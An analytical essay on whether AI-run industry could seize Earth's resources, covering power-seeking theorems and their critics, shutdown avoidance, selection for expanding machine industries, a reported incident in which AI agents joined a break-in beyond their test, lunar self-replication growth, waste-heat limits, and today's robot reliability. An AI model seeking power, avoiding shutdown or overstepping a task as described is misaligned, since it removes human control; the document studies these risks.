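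The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that the agent always finds the best plan, stands outside the world it acts on, and faces no rival unless it can predict exactly what the rival will do. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the result is also unsurprising. He compares the indifferent agent to himself, since the welfare of his coffee beans does not stop him grinding them every morning. He also points out that designers would set the value of the human region and could set it high. He is right that the model gives no reason to expect a low value. But it does show that indifference would not keep machines away, and the table shows that a high value is not enough if it is placed on the wrong thing.

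### The power-seeking theorems

A better-known set of results is an attempt to predict what agents would do when nobody knows their goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified world of separate states, in which each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, which is its reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that earn as much reward as possible over time.

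"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. One example is a small maze with a shutdown state and two rooms. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, so its average reward is 1/2. In the right-hand room, it can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward. The higher of two random numbers averages 2/3, so the room has a power of 2/3. In the left-hand room, it can settle in one state but must keep leaving the other, so the room has a power of about 0.58 for a far-sighted agent.

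Turner and colleagues then prove that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open. If the larger room contains a copy of the smaller one, swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours the smaller room into one that favours the larger. So at least as many reward functions favour the larger room as the smaller one.

In a simpler case, an agent must end up in one of ten states, nine in which it is running and one in which it is off, and it cares only about which one. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent will avoid being switched off 90 percent of the time. It does this because most of the states require it to be running, even though it places no value on survival itself.

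These theorems are about options and shutdown, and do not prove that machines would gather matter and energy. Turner and colleagues only conjecture, in a passage quoted by Thorstad, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". The proofs also assume that the agent acts optimally, which no real machine does in a complicated world.

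Alexander Turner, the lead author, came to doubt that optimal agents were the right thing to study. In 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to get the behaviour people want from a very capable AI system. He has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading. The work also assumes that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals reasonably well, which is sometimes false, according to a footnote in a later version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*. For example, a mining robot rewarded for tonnage might learn digging habits without acquiring tonnage as a goal.

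Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents behave optimally. Their theorem requires only a "retargetable" decision-maker, one that developers can steer towards different outcomes by changing a setting. If most outcomes require power, most settings will produce an agent that seeks it. This covers many more kinds of agent, including ones that make poor decisions. But Turner and Tadepalli label it speculation to extend the theorem to large systems trained by reward, which is the step that matters most here.

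### Objections to the theorems

The counting argument treats a machine's goals as if they were chosen at random, which they will not be. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the values of these four options were shuffled at random, helping would come out best only a quarter of the time, but that is no reason to expect ordinary people to attack old ladies. Although developers do not fully control what training produces, the resulting goals are not random, because training rewards useful work and punishes a great deal of bad behaviour. The real odds could therefore be much better or much worse than random choice would give.

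Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. In the example above, one could replace the single "off" state with 81 harmless dream states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. There would then be 90 end states, and by the same reasoning the agent would choose to dream 90 percent of the time. This would mean that developers could make machines safe by offering them plenty of dreams, which is hard to believe. The alternative is that a sensible agent would treat all the dreams as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do, including in the original argument about shutdown.

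Keeping options open can also conflict with reaching a goal. A car on a one-way street with four stops keeps every option by staying at the first. But if the stops have random rewards, the best one is further on three times out of four, so a far-sighted driver will usually move and permanently give up some options. Similarly, fuel is useless to a machine that never burns it. The theorems avoid this problem only by requiring a suitable symmetry, which the one-way street lacks.

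In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis by asking what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and, as Thorstad reports, towards keeping its options open. But he finds no better than even odds that it would make choices that promote its own survival or gather resources. He also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

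One critic replied that Gallow's models include no action resembling gathering resources, so they cannot show that agents would avoid it. The critic added that one of the models has only a single choice, whereas the benefit of an instrumental goal comes later. The criticism seems fair, because energy is useful for the other actions it makes possible, and a model without energy misses this. The regions model includes this feature, so it gives a better reason than the theorems do to expect machines to want resources, though only machines that could still use more of them to achieve their goals.

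Machines might not pursue resources, even useful ones. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows Gallow in separating the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that superintelligent agents would pursue it. Similarly, Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. Sceptics can fairly ask why a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would fail to understand that doing so was wrong.

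Bostrom argues that understanding and motivation are separate. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a machine could know exactly what people consider wrong and give it no weight. The Hugging Face break-in somewhat supports this, because many of the agents joined in despite noting that the break-in was outside their test.

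The break-in does not prove that the agents seek resources in general, because seizing computers was close to the work they had been given. A clearer test would give agents a task they could finish with what they had, leave spare computing power within reach, and count how often they took it. Even if they took it often, that would be only indirect evidence that machines would seize land and metal, which a program cannot take by copying itself.

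### Selection without a goal

Machines could also consume Earth's resources without any of them having a goal that favours it. The NASA team of 1980 noticed that machines that put copying themselves ahead of other work would outnumber the rest. The same reasoning applies to whole industries, even without copying errors, if they differ in how they invest. An industry that puts more of its output into new mines and power plants grows faster, so industries like it eventually own most of the machinery.

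It isn't enough for most machines to be easily satisfied, because a few that keep expanding can outgrow the rest. Suppose 100 robot industries start at the same size. Ninety-nine have already met their owners' needs and stop growing, while one keeps expanding. After seven doublings, it is 128 times its original size and larger than all the others together. Smaller differences in growth have the same effect more slowly. An industry that grows by 10 percent a year will be about ten times as large after 50 years as one that started at the same size and grew by 5 percent.

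Competition may also change how the machines behave. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) argues that rivals in a market, like rival species in nature, exploit one another's irrational habits and so tend to remove them. An agent with circular preferences, for example, could use up all its energy travelling from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back to Memphis, because it always prefers the next city. Omohundro notes that rivals can exploit only the weaknesses they have found, whereas a machine able to redesign itself would try to remove every weakness in advance. However, a perfectly rational machine can still have modest wants, and competition removes these only where they would make a machine lose its place in the market.

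Selection need not favour greed, either. As long as people decide which machines to build, the machines people like will spread, and obedience may count for more than fast growth. Wolves that tolerated people became dogs, which now greatly outnumber wolves. An industry with a single owner and no competitors would also face little pressure to expand. The pressure to expand returns when machines mostly buy from and build for one another, as in the loop of mine, steelworks and robot factory described earlier, because growth then depends much less on what people like. Selection for fast growth also requires room to expand, so a law that capped every industry's use of land and energy would remove much of the faster growers' advantage, provided someone could still enforce it.

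## How fast could a robot industry grow, and when would Earth feel it?

A robot industry that spends its output on building more of itself grows in proportion to its size. If it uses an amount of energy E₀ today and has a doubling time T, then after a time t it uses

E = E₀ × 2^(t/T)

The doubling time determines how much warning people would get. If a robot industry doubled every year, it would take about ten years to grow from using a thousandth as much energy as humanity to using the same amount. With a doubling time of 20 years, that growth would take about two centuries.

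### What determines the doubling time

A group of machines can copy itself only as fast as it can make its own weight in parts. If the machines weigh M kilograms, make p kilograms of parts an hour and run for a fraction f of the time, the shortest possible copying time is

t = M ÷ (p × f)

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes the group's 2013 model of lunar industry. The first landing delivers 7.7 tonnes of machines, including excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots for assembly. The printers together make 4 kilograms of parts an hour, and near the Moon's poles there may be enough sunlight to run them 70 percent of the time. At that rate, printing the mass of the first shipment takes 7,700 ÷ (4 × 0.7) = 2,750 hours, or just under four months.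 But the first refinery makes only poor alloys, so the second generation of machines has to be 2.5 times as heavy and takes about nine months to print.

Adding printers helps only up to a point, because each printer also has to print a copy of itself. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour, 70 percent of the time, needs about six months to print its own weight. (Metzger and colleagues give three months, which better fits their smaller, 169-kilogram printer.) An industry that relied on the 300-kilogram printers would therefore need at least about six months to copy itself, however many it had.

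Small differences in speed also compound. Away from the poles, the machines could run only 40 percent of the time, which cuts each generation's output by a factor of 1.75. After five rounds of copying, the industry would be about 16 times smaller than one at the poles (1.75⁵ ≈ 16).

Power can be the tightest limit on growth. If a solar panel needs a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture took, an industry running on such panels cannot double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else uses energy. The modelled lunar industry avoids this limit by making far more solar cells than it needs, so assembly time matters more. Metzger and colleagues assume that a robot needs four weeks to assemble an average machine in the first generation and eight weeks in the last. If robots take three times as long, people must either launch about twice as much mass, mostly extra robots,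 or wait another six to eight years.

### Six generations on the Moon

A factory that could copy itself completely from the start would be too heavy to launch affordably. Metzger and colleagues therefore begin with machines that cannot copy themselves. These build cruder machines, roughly at the level of the 1700s, and the industry then works its way back to modern technology with designs and electronics from Earth. It goes through six generations, each lasting about two years, and depends less on people in each one:

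| Generation | Who runs the robots | Level of machine intelligence | Source of electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People, from Earth or a lunar outpost | Insect | Complete machines from Earth |
| 2 | People on Earth | Lizard | Boxes of electronics from Earth |
| 3 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | Lizard | Circuit boards made on the Moon, chips from Earth |
| 4 | The robots, under close supervision | Mouse | Mostly the Moon, which now builds chip-making machines |
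| 5 | The robots, under loose supervision | Mouse | Chips made on the Moon |
| 6 | The robots, almost entirely | Monkey | Everything made on the Moon |
| Later | The robots, across the Solar System | Human | Factories in many places |

The animal levels come from the roboticist Hans Moravec. An insect-level robot has fixed responses, a lizard-level robot recognises objects by their function, and a mouse-level robot learns from success and failure. A monkey-level robot has a model of the world that includes other agents and their intentions, and a human-level robot can reason abstractly about new situations. Metzger and colleagues say that mouse level is enough to finish the lunar stage, though they expect the robots that leave for the asteroid belt to be at monkey level or higher. The difference matters for control because a machine without a model of other agents cannot foresee that someone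 plans to switch it off.

At full speed, 41 tonnes launched from Earth grow into 40,000 tonnes of machines with as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. At half speed, people need to land only 12 tonnes, but the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of machines and 60 robots. Metzger and colleagues estimate that growing at half speed delays the benefits by about eight years.

Smuggled chips could keep a young industry going, but a large one would have to make its own, even though chips weigh almost nothing. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the stolen crate, that 100 tonnes of machinery need only 100 grams of chips. A 40,000-tonne industry that triples in a year adds 80,000 tonnes and needs 80 kilograms of chips. If it keeps tripling, ten years later it needs about 4,700 tonnes of chips that year. Metzger and colleagues put the cost of reaching low Earth orbit at about $10,000 a kilogram, and landing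 one kilogram on the Moon takes four kilograms in orbit. Delivering that year's chips would therefore cost about $190 billion, and the bill would triple every year. Rockets seven times cheaper would delay reaching that cost by less than two years.

### From the Moon to a million times the United States

Metzger and colleagues then extrapolate. Their fifth generation uses about 10¹⁵ joules a year and the United States about 10²⁰, a gap of 100,000 times. If the industry triples every year, it closes the gap in

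ln(100,000) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 10.5 years

which agrees with their figure of 11. They add that the industry would exceed the US economy a million times over after 12 more years.

The arithmetic is sound, but tripling every year is the best case. Each set of machines in the model makes at most two new sets a year, so an industry triples only if every set does so and none wears out. The full-speed version grows from 7.7 to 40,000 tonnes in about 12 years, which is close to one doubling a year. An industry that doubled every year would take nearly 17 years to match American energy use, and one that doubled every five years would take 83.

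Several other assumptions look optimistic. The model's printers make 0.5 kilograms an hour, while the commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At that slower speed, one generation could take as long as ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in metal, which is sensible because casting is fast and well established. The model also doesn't simulate breakdowns, apart from retiring most machines after two years. The first landing includes only one metal refinery, so a serious fault in it would stop growth until someone repaired or replaced it.

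Chip-making by robots is less plausible. Metzger and colleagues expect that, after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as easily as people build them on Earth, but even on Earth this is difficult. The plan allows for cruder chips at first, but even these need very pure materials and dust-free rooms. The cost estimate leaves out the cost of developing all this equipment and the wages of the people who steer the early robots. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough and say it is meant to start a discussion.

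The 100-ton seed that NASA designed in 1980 was meant to copy itself without passing through cruder generations. The half-speed version of the newer model also stays near 100 tonnes before growing rapidly, which Metzger and colleagues treat as a sign that both studies found the right scale. The match is weak evidence, because the level depends on how much they chose to slow production. The expected weight of the machines did fall, from 4.4 tons of mining robots in the 1980 design to about a third of a tonne of excavators at the start of the newer one.

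Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a version of the NASA factory that grows outward as a single disc. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it and bring the soil in across the edge. This layout keeps transport distances short, but it cannot support exponential growth forever. When the disc's radius doubles, its area quadruples but its edge only doubles, so each square metre of factory gets half as much soil unless the robots work faster. Freitas and Zachary planned for the disc to stop at a fixed adult size. An industry that kept growing would have to send out new seeds, which would eventually compete for the same ground.

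### Doubling times on Earth

An industry on Earth would start with working mines, roads and power stations. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy using ordinary American production methods could double its physical output about once a year. He assumes that AI can do all human mental work, and can therefore run robots, but that technology otherwise does not advance.

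Binder's method uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Suppose there is only one industry, with machines worth 100. In a year it makes new machines worth 90, after paying for materials and power, and loses 10 to wear. If it reinvests everything, it ends the year with 180, close to a doubling. Binder does this calculation for about 400 industries at once, because making steel takes machinery and making machinery takes steel. He then finds the mix of industries that can expand fastest together.

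Economies grow much more slowly than this today, partly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, but more importantly because there wouldn't be enough workers to run extra factories. Machines that could supply the labour would remove the second obstacle. Binder estimates that the economy would then double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, tests how the doubling time depends on its assumptions. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the economy would take just over two years to double. Poorer ores would have little effect because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust it. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling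 time closer to two years than one. Construction delays matter more the faster everything else grows, since a factory that takes two years to build ties up machinery that could have doubled in that time. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut building times to three to six months, and notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

Binder cites several other estimates that reach similar growth rates, including one by Davidson and Hadshar in 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend on full automation, the assumption that sceptics doubt most.

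Some shorter figures measure how quickly a single robot would pay for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a $100,000 humanoid robot could do so in less than six months. Binder gets six weeks for a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock, since it would do about $260,000 of work in a year. These payback times explain why investors would rush to buy robots, but they do not show that the whole industry could double in six weeks. As robots multiplied, they would drive down the wage used in the calculation, and steelworks and power stations would still take longer to build.

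The first doubling would also be slower than later ones, because an economy built around consumer goods and services makes too few of the machines that make machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder simulates the shift towards making more of them, industry by industry, while holding consumption at its present level. In the simulation, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy output doubles after 4.3 years, quadruples after 6.2 and reaches eight times its starting level after 7.7. If existing plants run around the clock, these times fall to 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years. Construction delays would lengthen all these times.

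Growth could later speed up if production methods were redesigned for machine labour. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* looks at changes such as leaving out equipment that only human workers need and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 25 years is a poor investment if the industry will be a thousand times larger in ten.

### Objections to the one-year estimate

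Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is, according to the forum post that shares Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Binder partly concedes this, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. His calculation assumes full automation, so anyone who gives full automation a 10 percent chance should give the one-year doubling time no more than that.

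Partial automation might achieve much less. Jones and Tonetti argue that the tasks that lag behind limit total output, so rapid progress in others adds little. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This assumes they could learn the work. Twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings, fewer than the six needed to reach the waste-heat limit worked out below. As long as the industry needed people for one task in 20, those people could stop it by refusing to work.

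A robot industry could arrive decades after highly capable software if physical work is much harder to automate than mental work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, in which computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Mental work is fully automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The 80-year gap follows from the assumption that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as mental ones. If they needed a thousand times as much, the gap would be about 35 years. Binder expects no such gap. He argues that remote jobs such as engineering and animation already require the spatial reasoning and real-time control that a robot needs, and that the hardware exists.

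Readers of Part 1 also argued that chip factories might be the bottleneck because they are complex and slow to build. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, so the economy could afford to spend far more on them. One reader doubted that money could speed up such a complicated industry and suggested the shortage might appear only after a few doublings. Binder admitted he had not studied chip-making in detail, which leaves a gap in the estimate.

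Another reader asked who would buy everything if the economy doubled every month. The doubt is reasonable for an economy that serves consumers, since people can use only so many cars. It is less reassuring about a takeover, because an industry outside human control would not need human customers.

### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth's temperature stays steady when the planet radiates as much energy into space as it absorbs from the Sun. Burning coal, splitting uranium or fusing hydrogen adds heat, and Earth must get warmer to radiate it away. More efficient machines would not prevent this warming if the industry used the savings to grow.

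Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, assume that the planet reflects 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it. It therefore absorbs

0.7 × 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W

One percent of this is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times present human energy use, which Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts at 20 terawatts. Growing 60-fold takes just under six doublings, which would take about six years at one doubling a year and about 140 years at 3 percent annual growth.

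One percent more heat would by itself warm Earth by about 0.7 °C. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to radiate 1 percent more heat, Earth would have to be about 0.25 percent warmer than its average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C). The real warming would probably be nearer 2 °C, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. This would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. One percent is a convenient marker for danger, and nothing sudden happens there. But if the extra heat doubled every year, it would reach 4 percent two years later, so the exact choice of marker hardly matters.

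Nachtrieb and Smith choose a far more extreme marker, which they call the Kelvin limit: the point at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. They calculate that demand growing at 15 percent a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use, would reach it in 67 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, points out that Earth would become uninhabitable long before that. The 67 years would apply if all energy use grew as fast as AI's, because the calculation has energy use growing about 22,000 times, which fits only if it starts from roughly all the energy people use. AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's own share, growth of 15 percent a year would take a little over a century to reach the limit.

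Six years is also too short for an economy that starts with today's mix of industries. If the whole world followed the path that Binder simulates for the United States, six doublings of energy output would take about 8 years from the point of full automation with plants running around the clock, or about 12 years at present working hours. Construction delays would add to these times.

An industry on the Moon or among the asteroids would add no heat to Earth while it kept its energy there. But Metzger and colleagues want it to build solar power satellites that beam energy to Earth, which they call clean and highly scalable. The satellites would produce no smoke, but they would catch sunlight that would otherwise have missed Earth, so their power would warm the planet as much as the same amount of fusion power.

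### Solar panels and the land they need

Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that has already reached Earth. Most of it would have turned into heat where it fell, and some now turns into heat in a factory instead. Panels can still warm the planet if they are darker than the surface they cover. For example, pale desert sand might reflect 35 percent of sunlight and panels 10 percent. At a sunny site that receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night, the panels would then absorb an extra 50 watts per square metre. If they turn 20 percent of the sunlight into electricity, they generate 40 watts per square metre, so they add more heat than they supply in power. The extra heat would be much smaller over dark forest or sea.

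Otherwise, land runs out. At 40 watts per square metre, supplying present human energy use would take about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. Supplying 60 times as much would take 30 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa and a fifth of all land. If panels could cover every continent at that output, which is generous for cloudy and polar regions, they would produce about 300 times what people use now, or a little over eight doublings. Covering all the oceans with floating panels as well would allow less than two more doublings.

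| Growth in energy use | Heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | Panels on all land | Boiling point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 6 years | 8 years | 14 years |
| Doubles every 2 years | 12 years | 16 years | 29 years |
| Grows 3% a year | 140 years | 190 years | 340 years |

Solar power therefore gives a fast-growing industry only a couple of extra doublings, and people would feel the loss of land well before it ran out. Most crops cannot grow in a field completely covered by panels. Once panels covered a fifth of all land, two more doublings would bring that to four fifths.

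These limits matter much more to people than they would to machines. A government could ban further growth at 1 percent because its citizens need harvests and bearable summers. Machines outside human control would need neither, and a factory can run at temperatures that would kill wheat. Their computers would be harder to cool as the planet warmed, which might give them a reason to move some industry into space, but the heat might not become a serious problem for them until long after it had become disastrous for people.

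### Replicators as fast as bacteria

Living things copy themselves much faster than any proposed factory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days, and that one species of bacterium can double in less than ten minutes. It suggests that if machines could reproduce as fast as fruit flies, industry as a whole might grow at a similar pace. Duckweed shows that fast copying from simple ingredients is physically possible, but not that anything that smelts steel or makes chips could copy itself that fast.

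Fast copiers also run out of food quickly. If a single bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every ten minutes, they would outweigh the Earth within a day. The worry is that artificial replicators of this size might feed on living matter, as bacteria do, but have no natural enemies. If they fed too fast, the heat they released would drastically warm the planet. Earth's living things contain roughly a trillion tonnes of dry matter, and burning all of it would release about 2 × 10²² joules. Replicators that consumed it in a week would give off heat equal to 27 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs in that time. If they took six months, the figure would be about 1 percent.

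Satellites that measure Earth's radiation could detect heat on that scale, but by then the replicators would already be destroying forests and crops around the world. A slower outbreak that took 50 years would release less heat than people do now, so observers would have to look for dying plants instead.

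## How close are today's robots to running an industry without people?

Binder's one-year doubling time assumes robots that can do all the physical work in an economy. Robots in late 2026 are far from able to do that. Factories use millions of them, but most repeat programmed movements. Newer general-purpose robots can attempt unfamiliar tasks, but they fail too often to run a mine or a steelworks without people.

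The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China. At that growth rate, the number in use would double in about eight years. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth.

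Most of today's robots follow a script or a remote operator, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026). A typical arm in a car factory welds the same joint thousands of times. Only a small minority of robots perceive their surroundings and decide what to do, and these are best at getting around. They already deliver food in several cities and carry goods through warehouses. They also do simple handling jobs such as warehouse picking, but most tasks that require them to handle or assemble objects are still confined to laboratories.

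### Humanoid robots at work

Companies build humanoid robots hoping they could take over any manual job without changes to the workplace. So far, few do useful work. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the federation's first count of humanoid sales, about 7,000 in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Many went to research institutions or to companies that wanted them to generate training data. Carmakers were testing fewer than a hundred each, often fewer than ten.

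Other counts are higher, probably because they cover more kinds of robot. Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* cites market-research figures showing that the Chinese company AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had 44 percent of the market, which implies about 19,000 worldwide. But robots that have been shipped may not be working. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor newsletter from Nexithon Technologies, cites an estimate by the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot that about 20,000 humanoids were in place last year and only a few thousand were working. Most of the others were for entertainment.

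The same newsletter describes Agility Robotics, which listed on Nasdaq in November, valued at $2.5 billion. In the first half of 2026, Agility earned $174,362, sold no robots and had three at its flagship customer. It has an order from a related party for 1,000 robots, to be delivered from 2027. Many of the large numbers in this business are plans like this one. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes another, which is spread over four years and depends on successful trials. Tesla began producing its Optimus humanoid this autumn, but La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, an Argentine news report, says the company is keeping this year's robots for its own tests and data collection.

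City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives one of the more detailed accounts of robots doing real work. It reports that about a dozen humanoids at a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings for cars have loaded and moved more than 60,000 parts in a year, with a success rate above 98 percent. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. The figures have no independent audit. At 40 seconds a part, 60,000 parts take less than 700 hours, so the 1,000 hours of running time in the report must be the total for all the robots, which is less than two hours a week each on average.

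Speed is a smaller problem. A skilled worker loads a part in about 15 seconds and the robots take 35 to 40, but robots can work longer hours. Deccan Herald reports that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has predicted that Optimus could do five times as much as a person in a year because it can work around the clock. A week has 168 hours, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so a robot would also have to work faster than a person to do five times as much. At the bearing factory's speed, a robot that never stopped would replace about 1.7 workers.

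Demonstrations are harder to interpret. In November the Chinese company Xiaomi published a video of humanoids sorting car parts over an eight-hour shift. Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto*, a Romanian report, notes that Xiaomi sped up the video, in places by a factor of 100, and did not show the shift continuously. The company left out how many parts the robots sorted, how often they failed and how often people stepped in. An earlier Xiaomi test, in March, was more informative. A robot fitting fasteners succeeded 90.2 percent of the time over three hours, and by July the company claimed 98 percent.

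### Reliability and repair

A 98 percent success rate sounds high, but it isn't enough for a factory without people. A robot that takes 36 seconds per part handles 100 parts an hour. Suppose every failure takes five minutes of a person's time:

| Success rate per part | Average time between failures for one robot | People needed to help 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 30 minutes | 167 |
| 99.9% | 10 hours | 8 |
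| 99.999% | 6 weeks of non-stop work | Fewer than 1 |

A company could make money at 98 percent, since 167 people are much cheaper than a full workforce. Without any people, if each failed robot waited for help, half of the 1,000 would be idle after 21 minutes. At 99.999 percent, half would be idle after about a month. Robots can recover from some failures themselves, but then the recovery has to be just as dependable.

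The best robots in commercial use fall around the middle row. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that warehouse picking and unloading robots are more than 99 percent reliable, and possibly 99.9 percent. These robots do simple work in places people arranged for them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods, calls a person when it meets an item it cannot handle. Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, needs an employee to bring it to the right place.

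Machines also wear out, and repairing them is harder than making them because each fault can be different. The investment researchers Sacra report that humanoids made by the American company Figure helped build more than 30,000 cars at a BMW plant, and that their forearm and wrist electronics were a particular source of trouble. Replacing a wrist circuit means working with small connectors and floppy cables in a tight space. Rivière and Denain looked at a similar job, connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, and found that no robot had attempted the whole task. The closest thing they found to a robot assembling IKEA furniture was one that positioned planks of a single type while a person did all the screwing.

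### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

An industry without people would need robots that can handle unfamiliar situations, because mines, building sites and breakdowns vary. Developers are now trying to give robots this ability with general-purpose models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements.

Figure reported in September that its robots completed 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that a trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole task. That is a stricter standard than many demonstrations use, but Figure ran the test itself.

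Academic tests give similar success rates for much simpler tasks. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that picked a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. After learning from demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 8 of 25 trials under unfamiliar conditions, such as a carrot turned to a new angle. Further training, in which a second model scored its attempts, raised this to 17 of 25. This is progress, but with so few trials, the robot's true success rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 83 percent.

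Today's robots are particularly weak at handling new objects. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared versions of Google's robot model on real hardware, changing the background, the clutter and the object to be handled. Every version had a low success rate with new objects.

Independent tests remain scarce, partly because they are slow. Someone has to reset the table after each attempt, and a thorough test has to vary the lighting, the camera angle, the wording of the instruction and much else. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) finds that typical studies use fewer than 15 trials at a time, and *X2Real* (2026) adds that differences in hardware and surroundings make results hard to reproduce. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators in different places run two models on the same task and score both. This ranks the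 models more fairly, but the top model may still fail half the time.

### The dispute over dexterity

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, argued that companies were taking the wrong approach to teaching robots to use their hands. They record huge numbers of people using their hands and hope a model can learn from the recordings, as models have learned from speech, images and text. Brooks replies that those earlier successes also depended on engineers first putting the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep compressed speech intelligible.

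People have long known how to record, send and replay sounds and pictures, but Brooks says that nothing comparable exists for touch. Hands depend on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In one experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A video of her hands would show how they moved but not the sensations that guided them.

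Brooks also objects to what the robots learn. Most systems learn to map current sensor readings directly to the robot's next action. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so robots would need to learn plans as well. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Brooks discloses a commercial interest, since his present company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has to persuade investors who prefer humanoids, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

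The match experiment supports him less than it seems to. The woman did light the match, even though she had no feeling in her fingertips and no practice at working without it. A robot that learned from the start to rely on its cameras might do better, and it could have cameras in places where people don't have eyes.

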